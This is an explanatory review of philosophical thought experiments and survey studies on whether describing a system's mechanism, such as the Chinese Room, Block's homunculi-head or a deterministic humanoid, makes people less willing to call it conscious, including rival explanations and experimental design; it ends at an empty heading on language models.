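# Survey experiments on whether mechanistic descriptions make people less willing to call a system conscious

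## The hypothesis and where it comes from

Philosophers of mind often argue from thought experiments. They describe an imaginary system, ask whether it could think or feel, and count the answer for or against a theory of the mind. In several of the best-known cases, the author explains how the system works, part by part, and then expects readers to agree that it has no mind. In *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, a master's thesis at Georgia State University, Toni Adleberg (2013) proposed that the explanation itself produces much of the disbelief. On this hypothesis, people who think of a system as a set of interacting parts become less willing to call it conscious, whatever the system is really like. Because this is a claim about readers' psychology, researchers can test it in a survey experiment by presenting the same system in different ways to different groups and asking each group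 whether the system feels pain.

### Five systems explained by their parts

The oldest case is in Leibniz's *Monadology* (1714). Leibniz imagines a machine built to think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts that push one another, and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

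Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) challenges functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is its causal role between inputs, outputs and other states. Block imagines a homunculi-headed robot, a human-looking body with a crew of little men in its hollow head. Each man has one trivial job. When a certain card is up on the wall and a certain light comes on, he presses a certain button and changes the card. Together they make the body respond exactly as you would. In a second version, the Nation of China, a billion citizens with two-way radios replace the little men and run the body for an hour. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be either system. If there isn't, this kind of functionalism is false.

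In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but by following the rules to match symbols by their shapes, he produces answers that nobody outside can tell from a native speaker's. He still understands none of the Chinese. Some critics replied that the whole room understands, even if the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and still neither he nor the system would understand Chinese.

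Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment comes from a 1987 passage that Ruth Garrett Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (2014) reproduces. Lightning destroys Davidson's body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into a physical replica of him. The replica moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and no one can tell the difference. Davidson still denies that it has any thoughts or means anything by the sounds it makes.

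Adleberg sees one pattern in all of these cases. The author explains what the system does by the causal roles of its physical parts, and the reader, who has met the system as a collection of parts, cannot find a mind in it. The pattern fits the mill and Block's two systems well but the Swampman badly. Davidson says the replica cannot recognise his friends because it has no past and "never cognized anything in the first place". Apart from a remark in brackets about molecules, the passage hardly mentions parts, and a reader could accept Davidson's verdict without thinking about them. The Chinese Room raises a different difficulty, because Searle denies that the room understands and does not discuss whether it feels anything. Adleberg finds it plausible that readers deny it understanding because they have already denied it consciousness, a conjecture that could be tested.

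Block came close to the same suspicion when he wrote that no physical mechanism seems a very plausible seat of experience, "least of all a brain". If a brain looks no more plausible than a crew of little men, perhaps the doubt comes from looking at mechanisms in general and has little to do with the little men. Block answered that we know brains can support experience, because we have brains and experiences, but we know nothing of the kind about the homunculi-head. He also granted that his argument would be in trouble if someone could explain away the apparent absurdity of a conscious homunculi-head, as Adleberg tries to do with his hypothesis.

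### What the terms mean

In this debate, "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like for a person to feel pain. Leibniz's "perception" is broader, because it includes perceptions the perceiver is unaware of. An attribution is a person's judgment that a system has some property. If nine in ten people say that the Nation of China feels nothing, we learn something about those people, but not whether the Nation of China feels anything.

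Adleberg uses "intuition" to mean a judgment, or an inclination to judge that a person can override, that arises for reasons the person cannot discover by introspection. Someone who watches a cartoon triangle chase a smaller one may feel strongly inclined to say that the big one is angry, but reject this intuition because they know triangles have no feelings. A survey that records only the final answer will miss that inclination.

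A mechanistic description explains the behaviour of a whole system by the causal roles of its parts. A system can be a mechanism without being described as one. Human behaviour depends on about a hundred billion neurons, yet we seldom talk about our friends in those terms. An experimenter can therefore hold the system fixed and vary the framing. Under a mechanistic framing, participants read about the man, the rules and the slips of paper in the Chinese Room. Under a non-mechanistic framing, they read about what the room does as a whole, which is to take in questions and return sensible replies. This framing doesn't require a mentalistic description, which uses words for mental states, such as "the room wants to be helpful". Mentalistic descriptions are one kind of non-mechanistic framing, but they are risky in an experiment because they give participants the conclusion being tested.

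### Adleberg's argument

The argument is that a mechanistic description makes us less likely to see a system as an agent, and that we are not inclined to see a system as conscious unless we see it as an agent. A mechanistic description should therefore make us less inclined to see the system as conscious.

Adleberg argues that we see agents when we need them to make sense of behaviour we cannot otherwise explain or predict, so an explanation in terms of parts could get in the way of seeing one. The classic evidence is a short film that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944, in which two triangles and a circle move around a box, speeding up, slowing down and apparently reacting to one another. When asked to write down what happened, 33 of 34 viewers described the shapes as if they were people or animals with aims of their own. Shapes that glide in a straight line at constant speed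 do not usually have this effect. On Adleberg's reading, the viewer has no use for an agent in that case because a steady glide already has an obvious physical explanation (something pushed the shape). However, the comparison supports only part of the argument, because the two kinds of film differ in the movement itself and no one explained to the viewers how either film worked. A dull movement might fail to suggest an agent even if an explanation would not remove an agent the viewer would otherwise have seen.

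Adleberg also draws on brain imaging by Anthony Jack and colleagues. Their participants reasoned either about what people in stories and videos were thinking, or about physical puzzles, such as whether a flare fired straight up from a moving snowmobile will land in front of it after the driver brakes. Activity in some brain regions rose above its resting level during social reasoning and fell below it during physical reasoning, while other regions showed the reverse. Adleberg compares the two capacities to a microphone and an infrared detector that share a power supply, so that only one can run at a time. If so, a reader working out how the little men's cards and buttons interact will find it hard to think about minds at the same time. But Jack and colleagues used different materials for the two tasks, rather than two descriptions of one system, and did not ask whether anything was conscious.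 The most direct support Adleberg cites is a survey by Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran, in which neuroscientific descriptions of a person's behaviour lowered judgments of free will and moral responsibility. Adleberg extrapolates from those judgments to judgments of consciousness.

Adleberg also thinks that the way we first come to understand a system affects how we judge it later. We first encounter the Swampman as a heap of molecules, so we are slow to see a person when he later greets Davidson's friends. The friends, who never heard about the lightning, see one at once. Adleberg suggests that if Searle had described a room that holds conversations in Chinese and stopped there, readers might have found it easier to imagine that the room has mental states.

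### The AGENCY model

The link from agency to consciousness comes from the AGENCY model, which Arico, Fiala and colleagues (2011) proposed in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*. According to the model, certain simple features, including eyes, distinctive motion and interactive behaviour, lead us automatically to class a thing as an agent. We then expect it to pursue goals, and we are disposed to attribute desires, intentions and conscious states to it. An agent in this technical sense need not be able to reason about what it ought to do, so an ant qualifies.

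The theory grew out of research on infants. Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, credits the psychologist Susan Johnson with the idea that surface cues lead babies to class something as an agent, after which they follow its gaze, imitate it and treat it as having goals. The AGENCY model proposes that classing something as an agent also leads us to attribute consciousness to it. Everyday examples fit the model fairly well, since we readily attribute feelings to animals but not to furniture. Adleberg remarks that if a potted plant began to move towards the watering can, we might start to wonder whether it was conscious.

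Adleberg lists "contingent behaviour" as one of the cues and takes it to mean, roughly, behaviour that obvious physical causes do not explain or predict. Arico and colleagues refer in their abstract to interactive behaviour. On Adleberg's reading, a mechanistic explanation removes the cue almost by definition, because the behaviour is no longer unexplained. But if the cue is simply that a thing responds to what others do, the Chinese Room displays it however much we know about the rulebook, and the theory gives no reason to expect a mechanistic description to remove it. The first step of the argument would then have to rest on other evidence, such as the brain imaging.

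Adleberg presents the model as two claims. The first, sufficiency, is that classing a thing as an agent inclines us to attribute consciousness to it. The second, necessity, is that we have no such inclination unless we class the thing as an agent. The argument depends on necessity because, if something else could also incline us to attribute consciousness, a mechanistic description could stop us from classing a thing as an agent without removing the inclination.

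Writings on the model differ on whether it claims necessity. In a note to his 2010 paper, Arico reports that the co-authored paper, then awaiting a journal's decision, claimed sufficiency but not necessity, and adds that he himself accepts both. Yet the 2011 version does contain an "only if" claim, which *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (Björnsson and Shepherd, 2020) quotes. It holds that, typically, people feel a quick, automatic inclination to attribute conscious states to something only if they have classed it as an agent. The four authors probably strengthened the paper before it appeared. Even so, the claim is weaker than a flat statement of necessity, because "typically" allows exceptions and the claim covers only quick, automatic inclinations. The theory is therefore consistent with a participant thinking about the Nation of China for a minute and deciding that it probably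 is conscious.

The best-known evidence against the model comes from a survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007), who found that people judge agency and experience separately. Respondents credited frogs and fetuses with a good deal of experience but little agency, and gave God and robots more agency than experience. Arico and colleagues replied that the survey measured a much more demanding kind of agency than the model does, one that includes abilities such as self-control, morality and planning. A frog has little of that kind, but it can still count as an agent in the model's sense because it has eyes and jumps.

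Robots are harder for the theory to explain, because a robot can have a camera for an eye, move about and respond to people, and most of us still deny that it feels anything. Adleberg answers that we already believe robots are mechanisms and use that belief to override our first inclination. Adleberg expects that someone who had never heard of robots and met R2-D2 in a coffee shop would take it to be conscious. *You, Robot* (2014), a chapter by Nichols, Arico and Brian Fiala, also explains judgments about robots by two processes, in line with Nichols and Arico's account of how people attribute mental states in general. The reply is reasonable, but if every "no" might be a "yes" that the participant suppressed, yes-or-no answers alone can hardly count against the theory. For this reason Arico and colleagues timed participants' answers in a speeded task, on the assumption that suppressing an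 inclination takes time.

### The study Adleberg proposed

Adleberg ended the argument by proposing an experiment based on the speeded task, but did not run it. Participants would see a system paired with a property, such as "Chinese Room: feels pain", and accept or reject the property. The systems would be the five from the thought experiments. Some properties would be simple conscious states, such as feeling happy or feeling pain. Others would be controls that Adleberg intended as non-mental ("can walk", "can speak"). If one group also rejected the controls more often, its members might just be more inclined to reject any property.

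Pictures would encourage the first group to think of the systems mechanistically and the second to think of them non-mechanistically. Both groups would read the same mechanistic text, close to what Searle or Block originally wrote, because Adleberg wanted to be sure everyone was judging the same hypothetical system. For the Chinese Room, the first group would see the man inside consulting his instructions, and the second would see the room from outside, perhaps in conversation with Chinese speakers.

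Adleberg derived two predictions from the AGENCY model. First, participants shown the inside pictures should not attribute conscious states to the systems, while those shown the outside pictures should be much more likely to. Second, when participants shown the outside pictures say no, they should take longer to answer because they have to overcome an inclination to say yes.

Those participants would be ordinary people, whereas the thought experiments were written for philosophers. Timothy Williamson has argued that philosophers are experts at thought experiments, much as scientists are experts at running experiments. Adleberg knew of no evidence that philosophers form intuitions about consciousness differently from other people, and pointed out that philosophers have theories to defend, which could make their judgments worse rather than better.

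The shared text is the weak point of the design. It keeps the system constant, but on Adleberg's own hypothesis it should lower attributions of consciousness in both groups, whichever picture they see. Adleberg conceded that this might shrink the difference between the groups but still expected to find one, because people who believe a human being has a complete mechanistic description still treat other humans as conscious. That may be too hopeful, since participants have known humans all their lives but have never encountered a Chinese Room. If the two groups gave the same answers, the hypothesis could be false, or the text could have lowered attributions so much that the pictures made no difference. A difference would be more informative, but it would also need careful interpretation. The outside picture shows the room holding a conversation, while the inside picture shows a man reading,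 so participants might respond to the conversation, which is itself an agency cue, rather than to the absence of visible parts.

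## Rival explanations and what each predicts

If participants who read about the man and his rulebook are less willing to say that the Chinese Room feels pain, at least five explanations would fit. The description may stop readers from seeing an agent, or it may trigger a kind of reasoning that suppresses thought about minds. It may remind them that the room has parts, which would matter if people assume that nothing with parts can be conscious. It may give them information that reasonably changes their minds, or it may make the room seem less human or less able. The explanations predict different results for other judgments, so a study that also collects those judgments can tell them apart.

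### Dennett's three stances

Much of this debate uses terms from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, explain them with Dennett's example of a chess-playing computer. Taking the physical stance means predicting the machine's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. This works for a roof about to collapse under snow, but a computer has too many variables. Taking the design stance means predicting from knowledge of how the machine was designed. Someone who knows the program can follow its instructions to work out the reply to a given move, but the best chess computers are too complex for this too. An opponent does better to take the intentional stance, which means treating the machine as a rational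 agent with beliefs and goals and expecting it to find the best move.

The intentional stance is a way of predicting a thing's behaviour that doesn't require believing it has a mind. Thellman and colleagues give the example of Donald Duck chasing two chipmunks, which viewers explain by the duck's anger without believing that the duck exists. The stance also mainly concerns beliefs and desires. A player can take it towards a chess computer and still be certain that losing doesn't hurt the machine, so people can change stance without changing whether they consider a system conscious.

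A mechanistic framing can invite either of the other two stances. Leibniz's mill, with its parts pushing one another, suggests the physical stance, and Searle's rulebook suggests the design stance. Yet neither text helps a reader predict much. Someone who knows that the man matches symbols by their shapes, but has never seen the rules, still has to predict his replies by asking what a sensible Chinese speaker would say. If people gave up the intentional stance only when they had a better way to predict, Searle's description should hardly affect them. Adleberg's hypothesis therefore needs the stronger assumption that merely believing in a mechanical explanation discourages a mental one.

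Dennett thought that treating something as a mechanism discourages explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, which suggests that the two ways of thinking are opposites. One popular measure is built on this assumption. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, showed 353 French speakers sets of three photographs of a humanoid robot in everyday situations. Participants moved a slider between a mechanistic sentence and a mentalistic one, towards whichever they found more plausible. Anyone who found both sentences plausible had to leave the slider near the middle, as did anyone who found neither plausible. The answers fell into two clusters, one for scenes with a person in them and one for scenes where the robot was alone, so they don't show whether mechanistic and mentalistic thinking are two separate scales.

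Some evidence suggests that mechanistic and intentional explanations can coexist. Thellman and colleagues showed 90 students either a person or a humanoid robot doing things such as mopping a floor or burning a cake, and the two groups gave similar ratings of how intentional the behaviour was. Students explained the robot's behaviour by its intentions even though they knew it was a machine, but nobody had told them how it worked. To settle the matter, a study would have to ask for separate ratings of how well the parts explain the behaviour and how well aims and beliefs explain it. If the two kinds of explanation are opposites, a framing that raises one rating should lower the other.

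### Failing to see an agent

Adleberg's own explanation, which relies on the AGENCY model, is that a system no longer looks like an agent once its parts account for its behaviour.

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel showed viewers a film of moving triangles and told one group to interpret the movements as the actions of people, but viewers who got no such instruction also saw agents. Gordon and Hobbs (2017) report a total of 114 undergraduate women in three groups. A new study could test Adleberg's explanation by showing everyone the same film, but first telling half the viewers that magnets under the table drag the shapes along a fixed route. If those viewers wrote less about aims and feelings, hearing about the magnets would have made them less likely to see agents in the same movements.

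Adleberg thinks first impressions persist, so this explanation predicts that a mechanistic description will lower attributions of consciousness most when readers see it before the behaviour. Attributions of thinking should fall along with attributions of pain, because the model also ties desires and intentions to agents. A text that lists a system's parts without explaining what the system does should have little effect.

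### Mechanical and social reasoning

Brain imaging that Adleberg cites suggests a second explanation, that reasoning about mechanisms suppresses reasoning about minds. In *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains*, Jack, Dawson and colleagues (2012) scanned 45 students, each of whom did both social and mechanical tasks. Adleberg's thesis wrongly describes four separate groups. Half the tasks were written and half were on video. In each trial, students read or watched for 20 seconds, then had 7 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question.

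The students also spent 28% of the scanning time looking at a red cross and doing nothing. This baseline showed that each kind of task suppressed regions that the other engaged. Comparing only the two tasks would have shown that a region was more active in one than in the other, but not whether one task excited it, the other suppressed it, or both. The social regions lie in the default mode network, which most demanding tasks suppress, and the mechanical regions lie in the task-positive network, which those tasks engage. In resting scans of 396 other people, the regions with the most strongly opposed activity closely matched those found during the tasks, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.91 between the maps. The opposition therefore doesn't seem to come from the particular puzzles.

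Difficulty doesn't explain the difference between the networks either. The students got 82% of the social questions right but only 68% of the mechanical ones, so Jack and colleagues compared the easier mechanical questions with the harder social ones, and the difference remained. But other tasks also engage the "mechanical" regions. Maione and Liu (2026), in *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects*, scanned 28 adults and found that regions engaged more by physical objects than by social agents were also active during a spatial memory task. A hard text might therefore crowd out thoughts about minds even if it described no mechanism, and mechanistic texts are often harder to read.

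The suppression was clear while the students read or watched, but once the question appeared, the task-positive regions no longer stayed below their resting level in the social tasks. Survey participants also read first and answer afterwards, so if suppression affects their answers, it probably does so through the idea of the system that they formed while reading. People can switch between the two modes, as *Antagonistic neural networks underlying differentiated leadership roles* argues, so a reader who learns about the mechanism first could recover from the suppression when they reach the description of the behaviour. This suggests that attributions would be lowest when the mechanism comes last, which is the opposite of Adleberg's order effect.

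Suppression should also carry over from one subject to another. Jack and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had just worked on mathematical problems gave less money to someone in distress. If the same effect occurs here, solving the unrelated snowmobile puzzle should make participants less willing to say that the Chinese Room feels pain. Adleberg's point about agents gives no reason to expect this, because the puzzle does not explain the room's behaviour.

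Jack and colleagues' proposal also predicts that mechanical reasoning will reduce attributions of pain more than attributions of thinking. They describe a "phenomenal stance", an emotionally engaged way of thinking about experiences that reduces activity in the task-positive network. They contrast it with the "intentional stance", a detached way of working out what others think, as in a competition. This stance, which they define more narrowly than Dennett does, uses both the task-positive and default mode networks. Their study did not test the prediction, because its social tasks mixed beliefs, emotions and moral judgments.

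### Things with parts

David Barnett argues in *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind* (2008) that we naively think of a conscious being as simple, meaning without parts. This explanation needs neither agents nor rival kinds of reasoning. Barnett starts with a pair of people. There was something it was like to be Descartes and something it was like to be Hobbes, but it sounds absurd to ask what it was like to be the pair, beyond what each man felt.

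Barnett then changes the pair step by step to see whether the absurdity goes away. Replacing the two people with the whole population of the world or with two carrots doesn't remove it. Neither does shrinking Descartes and Hobbes, putting them in the skull of the mathematician Fermat and training each to do the work of one half of Fermat's brain. Finally, Barnett imagines looking at an unaltered human body through magic goggles of increasing power. The body looks solid at first, then like a mass of cells, and then like a galaxy of particles with vast spaces between them. As the parts become harder to ignore, Barnett finds it harder to believe that the body is conscious.

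All of this rests on Barnett's own reactions, so a survey would test it. Barnett also argues, in *You are Simple*, that conscious beings really have no parts, and Rickabaugh (2025) defends this claim in *Why There is No Us in Consciousness*. A survey would not necessarily test that claim, because people could assume it and be wrong.

The goggles help to separate Barnett's explanation from Adleberg's because they show a system's parts without explaining its behaviour. Researchers could tell participants that a system consists of forty thousand separate pieces without saying what the pieces do. Barnett's account predicts that participants will attribute less consciousness to the system, and less still if the text makes the pieces more vivid. They should also attribute less thinking to it, because Barnett holds that only something that has experiences can understand anything.

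Barnett also notices an ambiguity that could spoil the survey. "This body is conscious" can mean that the body is itself a conscious being, or only that a conscious being occupies it. A participant who says that the Chinese Room feels pain may be thinking of the man inside, and one who says the same of the Nation of China may be thinking of its billion people. Researchers therefore have to ask about the system itself, as distinct from anyone in it.

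Adleberg's chief evidence against Barnett is an experiment by Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres (1999), who repeated the triangle film but replaced each shape with a group of shapes. In some films, the shapes in each group moved together as if the group had aims. In the comparison films, the groups stayed still or moved in straight lines at constant speed. Adleberg reports that viewers ascribed desires and intentions to the groups that seemed to have aims and, when asked how many characters they had seen, counted each group as one. Viewers should not have responded this way if people refuse to see a mind in anything with parts.

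The result is weaker evidence against Barnett than it seems. A tight cluster that moves as a unit may look like a single object, and Bloom and Veres left open what would happen with a swarm whose members moved relative to one another. The viewers also spoke of desires and intentions, while Barnett's claim is about consciousness. *The Group Knobe Effect* (2019) has the same limitation, since its participants treated intentions, not consciousness, as belonging to the group and not just to its members. In a better test, researchers would show participants a loose swarm that acts as one agent and ask whether the swarm itself feels pain.

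The parts in such a test should be things without obvious minds of their own, such as gears or dots. According to *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off*, the more mind people attribute to a group, the less they attribute to its members. If the reverse is also true, Block's little men could lower attributions to the whole robot simply because each of them clearly has a mind.

### Learning something, or liking the system less

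Readers may also have good reasons to change their minds. Block suggested that our mental states may depend on the particular machinery we have, so we shouldn't assume that a system with very different machinery has a mind just because it behaves like us. Someone who hears that a room answers questions in Chinese may picture a person, or at least something with a brain, and then find out that it contains a rulebook. This explanation predicts that the effect depends on which mechanism is described. Descriptions of little men or rulebooks should make readers less willing to attribute consciousness, but a description of neurons should not have this effect on someone who already knows that people have brains.

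Barnett objects that Block's reasoning shows only that such a system *need not* be conscious, whereas the intuition is that it *could not* be. A survey can test this by asking participants to choose between "probably doesn't feel pain" and "couldn't possibly feel pain". Participants who have only lost a reason to believe the system is conscious should choose "probably doesn't". If most chose "couldn't possibly", Barnett's explanation would be better, at least for those answers.

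If people first imagine a human and then correct the picture, those who enjoy hard thinking should correct it more. Spatola and colleagues reasoned this way and expected such people to prefer mechanistic descriptions of the robot. Instead, enjoyment of thinking correlated weakly and positively with mentalistic answers (0.22 and 0.26). This is only slight evidence against the learning explanation, since the participants received no new information about how the robot worked.

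The mechanistic text may make participants less willing to call a system conscious only because it changes some other impression of the system. For example, a room full of slips of paper sounds slow and clumsy, so a reader may doubt that it can really hold a conversation. If so, participants should also become less willing to say that it "can speak", one of the controls Adleberg suggested. But that drop could also mean that participants are saying no to everything. To distinguish these possibilities, a study needs some controls that have nothing to do with ability, such as "weighs more than a car".

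Seeming less human is harder to measure. In Spatola and colleagues' study, people who preferred mentalistic sentences also tended to rate the robot as more alive and more sociable, but the correlations, between 0.26 and 0.44, were too weak for one measure to substitute for the other. Haslam's model of dehumanisation, which *Seeing human* (2013) describes, also separates likening people to animals from likening them to machines. Likening a system to an animal should do little to make its pain less believable, so a single rating of how human it seems would mix two different impressions.

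### The predictions side by side

The table assumes that each explanation works alone. Adleberg states the first prediction about order, and the others are inferences from how each process is supposed to work.

| Why attributions fall | Pain and happiness | Thinking | Control properties | Order of mechanism and behaviour | Composite that acts as one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers fail to see an agent | Lower | Lower | No change | Lowest with the mechanism first | Stays high unless the parts explain what it does |
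| Mechanical reasoning suppresses social reasoning | Lower | Lower, but by less | No change | Lowest with the mechanism last | Stays high unless readers must work out how the parts interact |
| People deny consciousness to anything with parts | Lower | Lower | No change | Little effect while the parts stay obvious | Low whenever the parts are obvious |
| Readers learn something relevant | Lower if the parts count against feeling | Lower if the parts count against thinking | Change only if the text bears on them | No effect once people have read both | Depends on what the parts are |
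| The system seems less human or less able | Lower | Lower | Abilities lower, others unchanged | No clear prediction | Stays high if it seems as human and as able as before |

The explanations differ least in what they predict about pain and happiness, the properties a researcher would naturally ask about first. Their predictions differ much more in the columns on order and on composite systems. Several of these processes could also operate at once. If one lowered attributions when the mechanism came first and another lowered them when it came last, their order effects could cancel. Finding no effect of order would therefore not prove that readers had simply learned something.

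### Why the study needs a neutral arm

All five explanations are meant to account for a drop in attributions, but an experiment with two groups cannot show that attributions fell. Suppose that participants rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely it is that the Chinese Room feels pain. The average is 2.0 after a mechanistic description and 3.5 after one that says the room "wants to help". The mechanistic description could have lowered the ratings, or the word "wants" could have raised them. The study of free will by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran has the same problem because, as Adleberg describes it, the texts without neuroscience explained behaviour by thoughts, desires and plans.

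A third group, the neutral arm, reads a short text that identifies the system without either framing. The researcher can then calculate two effects:

- **Lowering effect** = average in the neutral arm − average under the mechanistic framing.
- **Raising effect** = average under the mentalistic description − average in the neutral arm.

The lowering and raising effects always add up to the difference between the framed groups, 1.5 points in this example. If the neutral average is 3.4, the mechanistic description lowered ratings by 1.4 points and the mentalistic language raised them by only 0.1. If the neutral average is 2.1, the mentalistic language raised ratings by 1.4 points and the mechanistic description lowered them by only 0.1, which leaves almost no drop for the five explanations to account for. A study whose non-mechanistic framing contains no mental words can calculate a raising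 effect in the same way, but that effect measures how much a description of the whole system's behaviour raises ratings.

Jack and colleagues needed their resting baseline for the same reason, since comparing two tasks directly could not reveal suppression. A neutral text also serves as a baseline, but participants still think while reading it, as they do while resting in a scanner. Heider and Simmel's viewers saw agents without any hint, and participants in the neutral arm may do the same, or may imagine a mechanism. They may also rate the room so low from the start that the ratings could hardly fall further. If the neutral average were 1.2 on a scale that begins at 1, a framing that removed all remaining belief could lower it by only 0.2.

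## What earlier framing experiments found

In the experiments closest to Adleberg's proposal, researchers varied their descriptions of ordinary people, an imaginary humanoid and present-day language models, rather than of the five systems from the thought experiments. The results disagree. When participants read that a humanoid could behave in only one way, they rated its consciousness up to 1.6 points lower on a 7-point scale. A video explaining how language models work barely changed ratings of the models' minds. The experiments differed in what participants learned about the system, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

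### Explaining people by their brains and bodies

Determinism is the idea that, given everything that has happened so far, only one future is possible. Adleberg cites an experiment by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran (2007) for the effect of neuroscientific descriptions on judgments of free will and responsibility. The experiment kept determinism constant. In both versions of the text, something completely causes people's decisions, and only the kind of cause differs. Those judgments dropped when the description was neuroscientific, which fits the argument of *Determinism vs. Reductionism* (2006) that most people don't see determinism itself as a threat to free will, but do fear certain reductionistic or mechanistic descriptions.

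The experiment supports the first step of Adleberg's argument but is much weaker evidence about consciousness. Participants could doubt that people control their decisions without doubting that people feel anything, just as we don't think a man with hiccups chooses to hiccup but still expect him to find it unpleasant. Hardly anyone doubts that other people are conscious, so a mechanistic description of a person would have to overcome a very firm belief to change participants' answers about consciousness.

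Gray, Knobe and colleagues (2011), in *More Than a Body*, found that people who focused on someone's body attributed less agency to that person, meaning less self-control and capacity for action, but more experience. For example, they compared responses to revealing and non-revealing pictures. Thinking of someone as a physical thing therefore doesn't by itself make them seem unfeeling.

A picture of a body differs greatly from a mechanistic framing because it doesn't explain how the parts produce behaviour. Bare skin may also suggest that a person can be hurt, which gears and rulebooks do not. Still, the study gives researchers a reason to report attributions of agency and pain separately. If a framing lowers attributions of agency and raises attributions of pain, an average of the two could show no change.

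### A humanoid that can behave in only one way

Björnsson and Shepherd asked about consciousness directly. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In their first study, 151 people each read one of four texts about "a very sophisticated humanoid machine" that behaves almost exactly like a human being and fits easily into society.

One text described the humanoid as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs would always produce exactly the same behaviour, and another described it as indeterministic, meaning that the same inputs could produce different behaviour. Participants rated how far they agreed that the humanoid probably has a conscious mental life, which the question described as consciously seeing colours, experiencing emotions and making decisions. The average rating was 2.54 out of 7 for the deterministic humanoid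 and 4.17 for the indeterministic one.

The question's mention of decisions could have produced this gap, because people may think a deterministic machine cannot really decide anything. Björnsson and Shepherd therefore removed it in a second study with 79 participants, but a large gap remained, with averages of 2.71 and 3.98. In a third study, 152 people read versions of the determinism texts that no longer referred to the humanoid's "thought", and the gap shrank, with averages of 3.08 and 3.71.

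Researchers often compare such gaps by dividing them by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their group's average. The result is a standardised difference:

**Standardised difference** = difference between two group averages ÷ standard deviation within the groups.

This ratio is 0.96 (1.63 ÷ 1.69) in the first study, 0.76 in the second and 0.34 in the third. The average weighted by number of participants is about 0.6, but the third study was as large as the other two together, and its smaller result suggests that they overestimated the effect.

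The main difficulty for Adleberg's hypothesis is that both texts say "mechanisms" control the humanoid's behaviour, and neither describes its parts. The experiment varied a fact about the humanoid and kept the amount of mechanistic language the same, whereas Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran did the reverse. A machine that reacts in exactly the same way "again and again" sounds as though it cannot learn, or even remember what happened last time. Participants could have lowered their ratings because the humanoid seemed less capable, without thinking about it any more mechanistically.

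The other two texts come closer to Adleberg's idea that we see agents when we cannot otherwise explain or predict behaviour. In both, the humanoid's designers know all of its mechanisms in detail, but only in the controllable version can they usually predict what it will do and arrange situations to get the behaviour they want. If predictability makes a thing look less like an agent, the controllable humanoid should have seemed less conscious than the uncontrollable one.

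In the first study, the controllable humanoid scored slightly lower, 3.22 against 3.72. With only 75 participants, the result was compatible with anything from a drop of 1.4 points to a rise of 0.4. In the third study, 148 people read revised versions of the texts, and the controllable humanoid scored slightly higher, 3.56 against 3.38. Those averages and their spread are compatible with a drop of about 0.4 points at most. This is modest evidence against the idea that people are less willing to call a system conscious when it can be predicted, because participants only read that someone else could predict the humanoid and still couldn't do so themselves. Björnsson and Shepherd also suggest that the controllable text may have drawn attention away from the humanoid's inner life and towards the scientists.

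None of the three studies had a neutral arm to show whether one description lowered ratings or the other raised them. The controllability texts offer a rough substitute because they leave determinism out. Their ratings averaged about 3.5 in both the first and third studies. In the first, the deterministic humanoid scored about 0.9 below that average and the indeterministic one about 0.7 above it. In the third, they scored 0.4 below and 0.2 above. Both descriptions therefore seem to have shifted ratings, so the drop that determinism caused is probably only a little more than half of each reported gap.

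### Did lower agency cause lower consciousness?

In their third study, Björnsson and Shepherd also asked participants about the humanoid's agency. Determinism changed every rating. Agreement that the humanoid deliberates and makes choices fell from 4.06 to 2.33, that it has free will from 3.38 to 1.96, and that its wants and beliefs explain its behaviour from 3.66 to 2.54. The consciousness rating changed least, by 0.63 points. If mechanical reasoning had suppressed thought about experiences in particular, consciousness should have been among the ratings that changed most. But the study is a weak test of that explanation, because the text didn't give readers a mechanical problem to work through.

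Björnsson and Shepherd then tested whether determinism lowered ratings of consciousness by lowering ratings of agency. Psychologists call such an intermediate step a mediator. They drew up many possible causal diagrams, with arrows connecting the text, six ratings of agency and related matters, and the rating of consciousness. Each diagram implies a pattern of correlations, which they checked against participants' answers. They compared the diagrams using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that is lower for a closer fit and higher for extra arrows, so lower is better. By convention, a gap of 2 to 6 points counts as "positive" evidence for the lower-scoring diagram, 6 to 10 as strong and more than 10 as very strong.

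The best-scoring diagram had arrows from agency-related ratings to consciousness. Diagrams without any such arrow scored at least 3.6 points worse, and those with a direct arrow from the text to consciousness scored at least 2.5 points worse. The most likely mediators were free will, deliberate choice and moral knowledge (whether the humanoid knows right from wrong). This agrees with Adleberg's argument that people stop attributing consciousness because they stop attributing agency. However, both score differences are at the weak end of the scale.

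A deeper limit of the method is that the researchers could randomly assign which text people read, but not whether they saw the humanoid as free. Someone who likes robots might rate it highly on everything, so ratings of free will and consciousness could rise together even if neither affected the other. Nearly all the ratings did rise and fall together (their reliability as a single scale was 0.90, where 1 is perfect), so they may all reflect one general impression.

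The analysis also left the direction of some arrows unclear. The evidence of a link was strongest for moral knowledge, at about 40 points, but an arrow in either direction fits equally well. For beliefs and desires, the analysis favoured an arrow *from* consciousness, which suggests that people infer wants from feelings at least as readily as the reverse. These conclusions all assume that the diagrams leave out no important cause. A better test would have to vary the impression of agency separately, for instance by giving the humanoid eyes in half of the pictures while keeping the text the same.

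### Language models as machines, tools or companions

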